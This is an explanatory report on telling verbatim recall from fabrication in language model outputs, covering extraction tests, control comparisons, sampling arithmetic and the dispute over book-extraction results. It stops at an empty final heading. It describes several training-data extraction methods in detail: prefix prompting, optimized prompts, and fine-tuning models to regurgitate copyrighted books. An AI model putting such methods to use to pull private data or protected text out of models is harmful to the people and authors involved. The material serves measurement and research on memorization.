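# Telling verbatim recall from plausible fabrication in harmful model outputs

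## What recall and fabrication are, and why they are hard to tell apart

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, its training data, and stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of that writing leaves a record detailed enough for the model to reproduce it later. Output that comes from such a record is recall. Output that the model composes from general patterns, with no stored record behind it, is fabrication. The two can look exactly alike. Pérez Colomé (2026) reported in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no...* that Google's Gemini Flash gave strangers a Spanish engineer's private phone number as that of an online pharmacy. The digits could have come from a stored web page, a live search, or just the general pattern of Spanish phone numbers.

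The difference between recall and fabrication matters for several kinds of output. Personal details, such as phone numbers, are the familiar kind. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records that Meta's assistant gave a private person's number to a user who wanted a train company's contact details. Credentials are passwords, access keys and other strings that open an account or a system. Protected text is copyrighted writing, such as books and news articles. Accusations are claims that a real person committed a crime or did something disgraceful. Hazardous technical content would help someone do serious damage, and a model may be able to assemble it from ordinary textbook knowledge as well as repeat it.

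### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation. This procedure defines a probability distribution over whole strings, as Das and Srivastava (2026) note in *Innovation*, a theoretical paper on why models produce falsehoods. The generation probability of a continuation is the probability that the model produces it after a given prompt, which equals the product of its token probabilities.

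Take the prompt "The library opens at" and the continuation "nine every morning", and count each word as one token. Suppose the model gives "nine" a probability of 0.5. With "nine" in place it gives "every" 0.2, and with "nine every" in place it gives "morning" 0.8. Then

P("nine every morning" | prompt) = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08.

Small differences in per-token probability compound over a passage. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.99 each have a joint probability of about 0.6, while fifty tokens at 0.5 each have a joint probability of less than one in a quadrillion. A long passage that a model reproduces easily therefore has a much higher joint probability than a long passage that is merely plausible. The gap is much smaller for short strings.

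Decoding is the rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a prompt gives the same output every time, apart from small numerical variations between machines. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose the most likely token after "nine" is "on", at 0.6, and the most likely after "nine on" is "Sundays", at 0.2. Greedy decoding then yields "nine on Sundays", with a generation probability of 0.06, and never yields "nine every morning", even though that continuation is more probable. Sampling yields "nine every morning" about eight times in a hundred, so what a tester sees depends on the number of attempts as well as on the model. The temperature setting flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw without changing the ranking of the tokens. Flatter probabilities make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn,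 and *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that higher temperatures produce more false statements.

A language model gives every candidate token a probability above zero, as Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*. Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, any phone number has some chance of appearing, whether or not it was in the training data. The model's procedure for generating text has no separate branch for looking things up. It produces stored and invented sentences by the same multiplication of probabilities, and it doesn't label either kind.

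Training also pushes models to fill gaps. Its first stage rewards a model for matching the distribution of language as a whole, and a model that does this well assigns some probability to plausible strings that were not in its training data. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by only reproducing error-free training text, but it would then match that distribution badly. Errors are worst for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, their theory predicts that after the first stage a model will produce falsehoods on at least a fifth of birthdays. The team asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong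 dates.

Ramesh and colleagues saw models fill gaps in the same way when they deliberately weakened memorization. They further trained the language model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, with and without differential privacy, a method that limits how far any single example can influence the weights. The articles included 124 on AI topics, mostly things too recent for GPT-J's original training data. The team then prompted the models with the titles and checked the claims in the resulting articles against the originals. On average, the originals supported 37.7% of the claims after ordinary training and 31.6% after training under the stricter of two privacy settings. Where the privately trained models had failed to learn something, they usually wrote false content instead of leaving it out.

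### Memorization, extraction and two kinds of recall

A model has memorized a piece of training text when its weights encode that text. Extraction happens when someone gets the model to reproduce the text in its output. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, insists on the distinction because people often use the words interchangeably. Extraction requires memorization, so a successful extraction is evidence that the model memorized the text. But a model can also memorize text that nobody manages to extract, so a failed attempt may only mean that the tester chose the wrong prompt.

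A model can recall content without repeating its original wording. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) distinguishes verbatim memorization, in which a model can reproduce an exact run of training tokens, from factual memorization, in which it reproduces the content in different words. For example, a model might learn from a single encyclopedia-style article that cats see well in the dark because their eyes have more rods than ours, and later answer a question about this without repeating a sentence of the article. A search for matching text would miss this factual recall. The paper also describes stylistic memorization, in which a model reproduces the form of its training text with new content. This is probably much of why fabrications are credible, since an invented reference with the right punctuation or an invented phone number with the right prefix looks real.

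A simple test for verbatim memorization is to prompt the model with the first part of a training text and see whether it produces the rest. To study factual memorization, Kirchenbauer and colleagues needed facts that no model could have picked up elsewhere, so they had GPT-4o write news stories, blog posts and other documents about invented events. They mixed these into the training data of several open models at a rate of 5% and then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about the events. The models quickly fitted the bare lists of facts from which GPT-4o had written the stories, but training on these lists raised scores less than training on the varied documents did. The comparison isn't clean, because the set of lists was much smaller and the models went through it more often. Still, it suggests that a model can memorize a text nearly word for word and make poor use of the facts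 in it.

Scores also rose, only slightly less, on questions about events that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had kept out of training. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from learning general patterns in these stories, and the researchers could not say how much, even though they had made every document themselves. Sorting answers by origin is harder still for an investigator of a commercial chatbot, who usually cannot even search its training data.

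### Two meanings of "hallucination"

The common word for what models make up is hallucination, and researchers use it in two ways. For Kalai and colleagues a hallucination is a plausible falsehood, and Xu and colleagues use the word in the same way. Ramesh and colleagues, in their formal definition, instead call a claim a hallucination if the training data does not support it, and they say outright that this includes correct claims. (An early footnote in the same paper speaks of "false information", which shows how easily the two meanings run together.)

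The definition based on lack of support is older. Researchers studying automatic summaries asked whether a summary stuck to its source document. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls output "extrinsic" when the source neither supports nor contradicts it, and warns that such output is not always wrong. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds a completion date for the manuscript. The date may well be accurate, but it is not in the reference text. A chatbot often has no source document, so researchers began comparing its output with its training data instead.

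*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, argues for using "hallucination" when the question is whether what went into the model supports its output, and "factuality" for agreement with the world. Judging factuality requires an outside authority, and people can dispute which one to trust, whereas support can in principle be settled from what went into the model. In practice, factuality is often easier to check, because anyone can look up a date but few people outside a company can look through its training data.

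For harmful outputs, though, defining fabrication as falsehood would mean treating a correct phone number as a leak even if the model had guessed it. This report therefore defines fabrication by lack of support, whether or not the output is true. The support must be a record stored in the model, not just text in the training data. A birthday can appear once in the training data, leave no trace in the weights and still turn up in an answer by luck. Under Ramesh and colleagues' definition that answer is not a hallucination, but here it counts as a fabrication because the model had no record of the birthday.

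### Origin and correctness

Origin and correctness are separate properties, so they can occur in any combination. An answer is correct if it agrees with the outside world at the time it is given.

| Origin | True | False or outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | The explanation that cats see well in the dark because of the rods in their eyes, learned from an article | "The most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo", from a model whose training data ended in September 2023, to a user who asks after the Paris games of 2024 |
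| Fabricated | A birthday that the model supplies with no record of the person, and that happens to be right | A description of the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist |

The two examples on the right come from Bang and colleagues. A reader who sees only the answers could fact-check all four and still not know which row each belongs in.

How often a fabrication turns out true depends on the subject. Kalai and colleagues point out that each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. Das and Srivastava work out the general case. They use "innovation" to mean the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. They assume that true statements are rare among all possible ones, and that nothing in the data makes one unseen statement likelier to be true than another. It follows that a model that produces anything new will, with high probability,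 produce falsehoods. A long random password fits these assumptions well, so a model that produces a working one is unlikely to have guessed it.

Xu and colleagues separate arbitrary facts, which a model can only memorize, from rules, which let it infer things it never saw. A model that has learned to add can give the right sum for two numbers that never appeared together in its training data, and a model that has learned some chemistry can sometimes correctly explain a reaction it never saw. Such an answer is a fabrication in the sense used here, but it is correct mostly not by chance. Correctness is therefore good evidence of recall when the answer is a random string, but much weaker evidence when it is a technical explanation. Phone numbers fall in between. A guess will very rarely match a particular person's number, but where a large share of the possible numbers are in use, a well-formed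 guess will often belong to somebody.

### Retrieval and copying from the prompt

A chatbot's answer can also come from retrieval, since many chatbots can take content from a web search or a file that the user supplies. A reporter at Gizmodo asked several chatbots for the reporter's own phone number. ChatGPT produced a real one, several years out of date, and appears to have found it in a PDF of a public-records request that the reporter had once made. If it did, the answer doesn't show whether the model's weights also contain the number. Deleting the PDF or blocking the search tool from reading it might stop the disclosure, but neither step would remove a number that the model had memorized.

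The content can also come from the prompt. In Cooper's example, a user gives a chatbot the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter novel and tells it to repeat the sentence. The output would match the book word for word even if the model had never been trained on the book.

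## When a match with training text shows recall

To rule out copying from the prompt, a tester has to withhold the text in question and see whether the model produces it. In a test called discoverable extraction, the model gets the first part of a training passage, usually 50 tokens, and the passage counts as extracted if greedy decoding produces the rest token for token. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, describe this as the standard measure in both research and companies' published reports on new models.

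The procedure suits a researcher who already has the training text. Someone investigating a harmful answer has only the output and must first find the text it may have come from. Once they have a match, both need to determine whether the model could have produced these words without having memorized them.

### Why 50 tokens

The accepted minimum for a match is 50 tokens, which Cooper puts at roughly 37 English words, because a chance match becomes less likely with each added token. If a model that had never seen a passage gave each correct token a probability of 0.5, it would reproduce seven tokens (about five words) once in 128 attempts and ten tokens about once in a thousand, but practically never 50.

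The 50-token threshold is a convention that assumes ordinary prose. A model can count from 1 to 100, which takes well over 50 tokens, without having memorized any particular document. Carlini and colleagues encountered this problem in 2021, in the first study to extract training data from a large language model. Cooper and colleagues recount that many of the model's high-probability outputs were number sequences or a single phrase repeated. To filter these out, the 2021 team compared the model's probabilities with a second measure, either a smaller model or an ordinary file-compression program, and kept only text that was unexpectedly probable by comparison.

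Researchers also require a long match because they regard a false claim of memorization as worse than a missed case. A match of 20 or 30 tokens therefore doesn't settle whether the model recalled the text or made it up.

### Searching the training data

When a developer publishes its training data, an investigator can search it for the model's output. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace finds training passages that match what a model has written. A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that the model memorized it, since a common phrase appears thousands of times in any large collection.

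Most developers keep their training data secret, so when Nasr and colleagues carried out the first large-scale extraction of training data from a commercial model in 2023, they checked its outputs against a large collection of web text instead. If a model without live search produces a long passage from a web page, that page or a copy of it was very probably in the training data. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that a passage was not in the training data, because no such collection covers everything a developer used.

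How a tester defines a match makes a large difference. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Xinyue Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) extracted long passages of copyrighted books from GPT-4o and two other models with undisclosed training data. They searched two web collections, of 3.71 and 4.51 trillion tokens, for up to 50 of the longest passages for each of 81 books. About 61% of the passages, and about 90% of those longer than 150 words, had no exact match. When the team ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, only about 13% of the passages over 150 words were still missing, because most of the apparent misses were on the web in slightly altered copies.

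The same researchers found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or Library Genesis, two pirated collections, and call this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models trained on complete copies. But a book's availability doesn't show that a particular company used it, and most of the long passages were on the open web in some form. A more direct hint came from Google's own filter, which often made Gemini return an empty answer with a notice citing the book's title. Xinyue Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of those books to check outputs against.

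### Comparing with text the model cannot have seen

A fixed minimum length is a rough guess at how predictable text can be. Cooper and colleagues instead measure predictability with what they call a matched comparison, running the same test on two groups of passages. The candidates are passages that were, or may have been, in the training data. The controls are passages from outside the training data that resemble the candidates in source, format and length. A model cannot have memorized the controls, so the rate at which it reproduces them shows how often prediction alone can produce a match.

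Each passage gets a score for how easily the model generates it. Under greedy decoding the score is 1 for an exact reproduction and 0 for anything else. The generation probability can also serve as the score, which allows finer distinctions. For a candidate s and N controls, the conformal p-value is

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

Suppose there are 99 controls and two score at least as high as the candidate. Then p = 3/100 = 0.03. If the candidate were a non-member chosen in the same way as the controls, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it would land in the top three 3% of the time.

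The tester picks a tolerable false-positive rate beforehand, say 5%, and claims memorization when p is no higher than that. With 99 controls, the candidate must score above the fifth-highest control, because a tie counts against it. The number of controls also limits how strict the test can be, since p can't fall below 1/(N + 1) with N controls. So 99 controls can't support a claim at 0.1%, but 5,000 can support one at about 0.02%.

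If a candidate passes, the result supports the claim that the model trained on this passage, or on something very close to it, and memorized it. The claim includes close matches because Cooper and colleagues count near-duplicates as members of the training data, within a tolerance that the tester chooses. A failure, like any failed extraction, is not evidence either way, so the test can't measure how much a model has memorized in total.

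The guaranteed false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls a tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate is above 0.1% for 44% of possible sets, although it stays at or below 0.18% for 95% of them. The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so a tester who checks 5,000 non-members at 0.1% should expect about five false positives. Keeping the chance of any false positive across all 5,000 at 0.1% would take about five million controls under the simplest correction for multiple testing.

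The test depends on how closely the controls match the candidates. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low and false positives get through. If some controls contain old text that the model did see, the threshold is too high, so the test misses some recall, but the claims it does support are no less safe. Some texts have no proper control. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use other mysteries or general prose and qualify the claim accordingly.

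### The Wikipedia experiment

Cooper and colleagues tried the comparison on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public and ends in December 2023. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and that cutoff, all known to be in the training data. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced either the next 10 or the next 50 tokens exactly.

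| Length of continuation | Members reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the member rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

The floor is the share of controls that the model reproduced, raised slightly by the same "plus one" as in the p-value. In the 10-token experiment, the model reproduced 7.54% of the passages, and it reproduced text it had never seen at about a quarter of that rate. Without controls, the full 7.54% would have looked memorized. The comparison doesn't show which individual matches are due to chance. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced 37 members and one control, but that control turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so even the floor of 0.04% is too high.

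The 0.74% also undercounts what the model had memorized, because greedy decoding gives only a yes or no for each passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using generation probabilities as scores and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 10 tokens, the model gave so many unseen continuations a probability near 1 that a training passage needed a probability above 0.95 to pass. At 50 tokens, a probability of about nine in a million was enough. With the false-positive rate subtracted, 1.06% of training passages passed at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50. Short matches are much more common, but a tester can confidently call more passages memorized by using long ones.

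Old text among the controls had a large effect at the strictest setting. Cooper and colleagues eventually identified 12 contaminated controls out of 5,000. When they removed them, the share of 50-token passages they could call memorized rose from 0.44% to 3.06%. A date after the cutoff is evidently not enough to make a control clean, because new articles reuse old sentences. (The team met the same problem with whole books, where the control was a newer book by the same author.)

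### Prompts that can make any text come out

Controls can also show that a match came from the prompt rather than from memory. Cooper and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of each of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and told it to repeat them. It did so exactly for 70.1% of those entries and for 70.6% of 3,000 entries from after the training cutoff. Because the model did about as well on entries it could not have memorized, these exact matches are not evidence of memorization.

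Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this loophole in 2021, noting that a request to repeat a sentence would make any string count as extractable under their definition. Simply rewording the definition would not have fixed this, since a prompt could instead give the sentence in capitals and ask for it in lower case. They avoided the problem by using only short prompts. Nasr and colleagues' 2023 definition allows any prompt that someone without access to the training data could write, including a request to repeat a sentence. A tester who runs controls doesn't need to ban any prompt, because a prompt that gets the model to output any string also raises the controls' scores.

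The problem is harder to spot in a test that Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024. They count a text as memorized if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it. They find the prompt by automatic search, and it often looks like gibberish. One of their examples is a line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". Cooper and colleagues repeated the search with Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for this 17-token line. Then they tried a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training cutoff. It begins "You're allowed to think about the worst possible scenario". A 22-token prompt produced the 23-token remark, so it passed the test too.

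Llama 2 cannot have memorized something Brunson had not yet said. It may have memorized the Gretzky line, which is all over the internet, but passing this test doesn't prove it did.

The Brunson remark is a slightly flawed counterexample. It passes the test only narrowly, and its prompt contains several words of the remark, whereas the Gretzky prompt contains none of the line's main words. Cooper and colleagues also had to change the criterion for success, because prompts that the original software marked as successful often failed to produce the text. They required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token, which can mean a probability of only about 9% for the whole 23-token remark. Schwarzschild and colleagues found no false positives in their own controls, which used random strings and news articles from after the training cutoff. But they ran those controls on different models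 from those used for their main results, and neither kind of text much resembles a famous quotation.

### Completing text that researchers had removed

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Ken Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and found passages the models could complete. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

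The models were small by current standards, with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights, and were trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. The team prompted a model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 documents. The 40% comes from the mildest filter, which deleted only exact copies of these 50-token passages. The strictest filter also deleted stretches of text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a passage, and the new models still completed about 1% of the passages.

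Ken Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text similar to a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every passage in the sample. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which replicates the experiment on an OLMo model with a billion weights, suggests why. Many of the passages that this model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, and an exact filter treats two licences as different texts even if only the copyright year differs. As the filter got stricter, the surviving passages were increasingly patterns that a model can continue without having memorized them, such as counting in Roman numerals. The team found no case in which a model had creatively composed an unseen passage.

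Ken Liu and colleagues then produced the effect on purpose. They chose three recent texts of about 250 tokens each, including part of a *New York Times* article, and created as many as 2,000 damaged copies of each, replacing tokens at random in some and switching letters between upper and lower case in others. None shared a long run of tokens with the original. After a little further training on the copies, many models could produce the original text. Even the smallest, with half a billion weights, could do so after training on copies in which half the tokens were random. Training on copies that each held one short chunk of the text, surrounded by random tokens, mostly didn't work.

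Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of a training text is a member for practical purposes, and that a model which completes one is recalling it. On this view, many of the deleted passages were still in the training data as near-duplicates. They also present the 2025 paper as arguing that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, which overstates the disagreement. Ken Liu and colleagues themselves call some of the surviving passages de facto members, and they report that the passages a model can complete and the passages it trained on overlap heavily. They mainly criticize defining membership by shared runs of text. OpenAI, for example, looked for 50-character overlaps to check whether test questions had leaked into GPT-4's training data, and Meta looked for eight-token overlaps for Llama 3.

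The reply works better for natural cases than for deliberate ones. A copy with every second token replaced is not a near-duplicate under any small tolerance, yet models learned the original from such copies. Someone would need to have the text already and deliberately disguise it, so such copies matter more for detecting tampering than for explaining an ordinary leak. Also, the main deletion experiments tested for 25 tokens, half the accepted minimum.

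A long match with unpredictable text is good evidence that the model learned the wording in training, but it doesn't show which document the wording came from. If the training data contains several slightly different copies of a leaked letter, deleting one and retraining may not stop the model from reproducing the letter.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

In 2026 the argument over short matches reached copyright litigation. Xinyue Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, training them further on one author's books to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books not used in this training. They report that, across 81 test books by 47 authors, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with unbroken passages of more than 460 words. Cooper published a critique after people involved in current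 or planned lawsuits asked about using the paper as evidence.

The two headline figures measure different things. A 460-word passage is one continuous run in one output. The percentage is what the researchers call book memorization coverage, the share of a book's words that were matched by at least one output. They split each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, generated 100 outputs for each excerpt, and compared every output with the entire book. Words in the book counted as matched if they were part of a sequence of at least five consecutive words that also appeared in an output. The outputs for one book add up to about 100 times its length, so there are many chances for a five-word match.

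Cooper first objects that five words is far below 37. A run such as "two cups on the table" could come from a particular novel or from a general command of English. If the phrase occurs six times in the book, a single output that contains it marks all six places. In 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its target excerpt.

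The summaries are the other weak point, because they put names, details and some phrases from the text that the model was supposed to recall into each prompt. GPT-4o wrote them from the original excerpts, at about half the length and in the same order of events. Xinyue Liu and colleagues tried to correct for this by discarding any five-word run that also appeared in the prompt. Cooper uses an invented example to show why that may not be enough. A summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo who decides, with his companion Sam, to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the imaginary book contains the same eight words. The prompt supplied nearly all of them, but never five in a row, so the match counts as memorized text.

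The researchers could have measured how much these two problems inflate the figures by running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training cutoffs. Instead, they varied the fine-tuning material. Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as a living author's, and machine-written stories worked much less well. The researchers take this as a sign that fine-tuning on real books reactivates what the models had already memorized. Cooper answers that this comparison changes the fine-tuning material but not the test book. Real novels might make a model better at turning a summary into novelistic prose. Even after fine-tuning on machine-written stories, GPT-4o "covered" 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result that the version Cooper reviewed described as near-zero extraction.

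None of this applies to the long passages. Cooper accepts that runs of hundreds of words are genuine extraction, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning can bring out large amounts of memorized text. The paper's experiment with Llama 3.1 405B supports this view. Before the model was trained as a chatbot, its longest run from a test book was 2,680 words. The chat version scored far lower on coverage, but fine-tuning recovered most of the difference, so chat training apparently hides memorized text without removing it. Coverage is a doubtful measure, but it isn't needed to interpret a run of 2,680 words.

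What appears to be a later version of the paper doesn't cite Cooper's note, but it includes three analyses that bear on the criticism. One of them sorts the covered words by the length of the longest matching run that contains them:

| Length of matching run | Models fine-tuned on a different author | Models fine-tuned on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
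| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

These figures largely support Cooper's point about the headline number. Average coverage with a different author was 48.5% of a book, but runs of 50 words or more account for only about 5.6% of that, or roughly 3% of a book. Some books are far above that average, however. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* in runs of more than 50 words, so the claim of extensive memorization holds for those books even by the stricter standard.

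The new version also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. When Xinyue Liu and colleagues compared pairs of unrelated books, average coverage was 0.9%. When they compared a book with what the fine-tuned models had written for an unrelated book, it was 11.1%. As they point out, this is well below their results, but it is still nearly a third of the average coverage for models fine-tuned on the same author (35.2%). The control probably also understates how much coverage can arise without recall, because its prompts described a different book and so could not leak the names and events of the book under test.

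The third analysis addresses leakage directly. On average, the summaries contained 57% of the proper nouns in the excerpts and about 20% of the other significant words. Xinyue Liu and colleagues checked 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model and found almost no correlation between how close the summary was and how long the longest verbatim match was. That is a good reason to think the summaries don't explain the longest matches. But Cooper's suspicion was about the runs of five to nine words that make up most of the coverage, not the longest matches, and the analysis looks only at the longest match for each excerpt.

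## How readily a memorized text comes out

A long, unpredictable match shows that a model memorized a passage, but not how often the passage would come out in ordinary use. Discoverable extraction queries the model once with greedy decoding and records whether the passage comes out. Many commercial models sample their answers instead, and people can ask more than once.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a memorized passage that the yes-or-no test misses. The open model Pythia 12B was prompted with the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data. For the next 36 tokens, the model's top choice was correct. At the 37th, the correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the output drifted away from the original. Under the yes-or-no test, the passage therefore counts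 as not extractable. But if the 37th token is correct, every remaining token is again the model's top choice. Sampling produces the whole continuation with a probability of 16.2%, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the risk. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token continuation a probability of 0.9. Each is the top choice, so greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, while sampling reproduces it only about once in 200 attempts.

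### The chance of at least one success

Hayes and colleagues replace the yes or no with what they call probabilistic extraction, which measures how many attempts someone would need for a given chance of seeing the passage at least once. Let p be the generation probability of the passage after a certain prompt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

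P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Solving for n gives the number of attempts needed for a chance of at least c:

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p).

If a model has a probability p = 0.001 of producing a passage on each attempt, the chance of seeing the passage at least once is below 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. Reaching a 95% chance takes 2,995 attempts. When p is small, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3/p.

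The same arithmetic limits what an investigator can conclude from failing to reproduce a reported leak. If twenty attempts with the same prompt and settings all fail, the investigator can rule out, at 95% confidence, only leak probabilities above about 14% per attempt. Ruling out probabilities above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 failed attempts.

A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can compute p in one pass over the known text, without sampling. Hayes and colleagues checked this method on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 outputs for each, and the observed frequencies matched the formula. If a provider shows only finished answers, outsiders have to estimate p by sampling, which takes many outputs when p is small.

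Greedy decoding overstates the risk from a user who asks a few times and understates the risk from one who persists. The team tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in the training data of the Pythia models. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling could extract up to 9.04% with enough attempts. For Pythia 12B the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Sampling can't extract every email because the software drew only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a passage that needs a less probable token at any point can never appear. Sampling also takes many attempts to extract an email reliably. If a user wants to be 99.9% sure of seeing an email, the sampled rate for Pythia 2.8B stays close to zero with fewer than ten attempts and takes about 169 to reach the greedy rate of 1.3%.

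The greedy rate can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but GPT-Neo reproduced more of the emails for any given number of attempts.

Hayes and colleagues ran the same calculation on 10,000 emails that Pythia 2.8B had not seen, to check whether the model would produce any text given enough attempts. After 500,000 attempts, the model had a 90% chance of producing 0.3% of the unseen emails, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. Some of the gap may come from how predictable the two kinds of mail are, since the unseen emails came from a collection for testing spam filters and the training emails were office correspondence.

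### Four books and their controls

Cooper and colleagues applied their matched comparison to whole books, using closer controls. They chose four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B and paired each with a book that the same author published after the model's training cutoff. They moved through every book in small, overlapping steps, giving the model 50 tokens at each step and computing the probability of the next 50.

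The most probable passage in the control book shows how predictable this author's prose can be without memorization. The team rounded that passage's probability up to the next power of ten and used the result as the threshold for the older book. Any passage in the older book with a probability above the threshold counts as memorized.

| Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Share of the book memorized |
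|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^-21 | 68.5% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^-24 | 31.3% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^-27 | 53.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^-24 | effectively none |

A threshold of 10^-21 is stricter than it looks, because over 50 tokens it amounts to an average probability of about 0.38 per token. No passage of new prose in *The Secret of Secrets* exceeded it, and only one passage in *Killer Instinct* did.

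Here too the team had to remove quotations of older text from the controls. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and one well-known quotation could push the threshold close to 1. The researchers used Claude to trace the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person checked each passage before removing it.

The threshold is the maximum from a single control book, so it doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate, and a different control might have set it somewhat higher or lower. This matters most for passages just above the threshold. But even if the threshold were 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* would still count as memorized, so the result doesn't depend on borderline cases.

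### Memorized, but out of reach

By the formula above, a passage with a probability of 10^-21 needs about 3 × 10^21 attempts for a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand queries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues use 100,000 queries as an example of a realistic budget. A passage needs a probability of at least about 0.00003 to have a 95% chance of appearing within that budget.

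Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets that standard word for word. About another 56% of the book is memorized, but sampling would almost certainly not produce it. Even the 12.3% figure depends on favorable conditions, because the budget applies to each passage separately and every prompt contains the 50 tokens that come before the passage in the book.

Earlier definitions of extractable text didn't say how many attempts extraction might take. Cooper and colleagues propose calling a text extractably memorized if its score exceeds the threshold from a matched comparison and a fixed procedure generates it within n queries with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure (5% in the book experiment). The first condition excludes text that is merely predictable, and the second excludes memorized text that is too unlikely to be generated within n queries.

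Under this definition, extractability depends on the budget as well as on the model and the text. Neither team prescribes a budget. Hayes and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the content, since a small chance of extraction is harmless for a stock phrase but may not be for personal data. They suggest that a provider could set n above the number of queries an attacker can make, and enforce that number with a query limit.

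A limit on queries wouldn't protect every text that is unlikely to appear in a random sample, because there are other ways to get text out of a model. Cooper and colleagues also used a systematic search that takes about as much computation as 20 samples. It recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, including 1.8% of the book that probably wouldn't have appeared in 100,000 random samples. The revised definition therefore covers any decoding procedure that takes a comparable amount of computation.

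The 68.5% figure describes what the model's weights encode, while the 12.3% figure is closer to what a determined user could obtain. The lower figure may matter more in copyright law, because Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to find a copy in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract.

### Outputs that are only partly recalled

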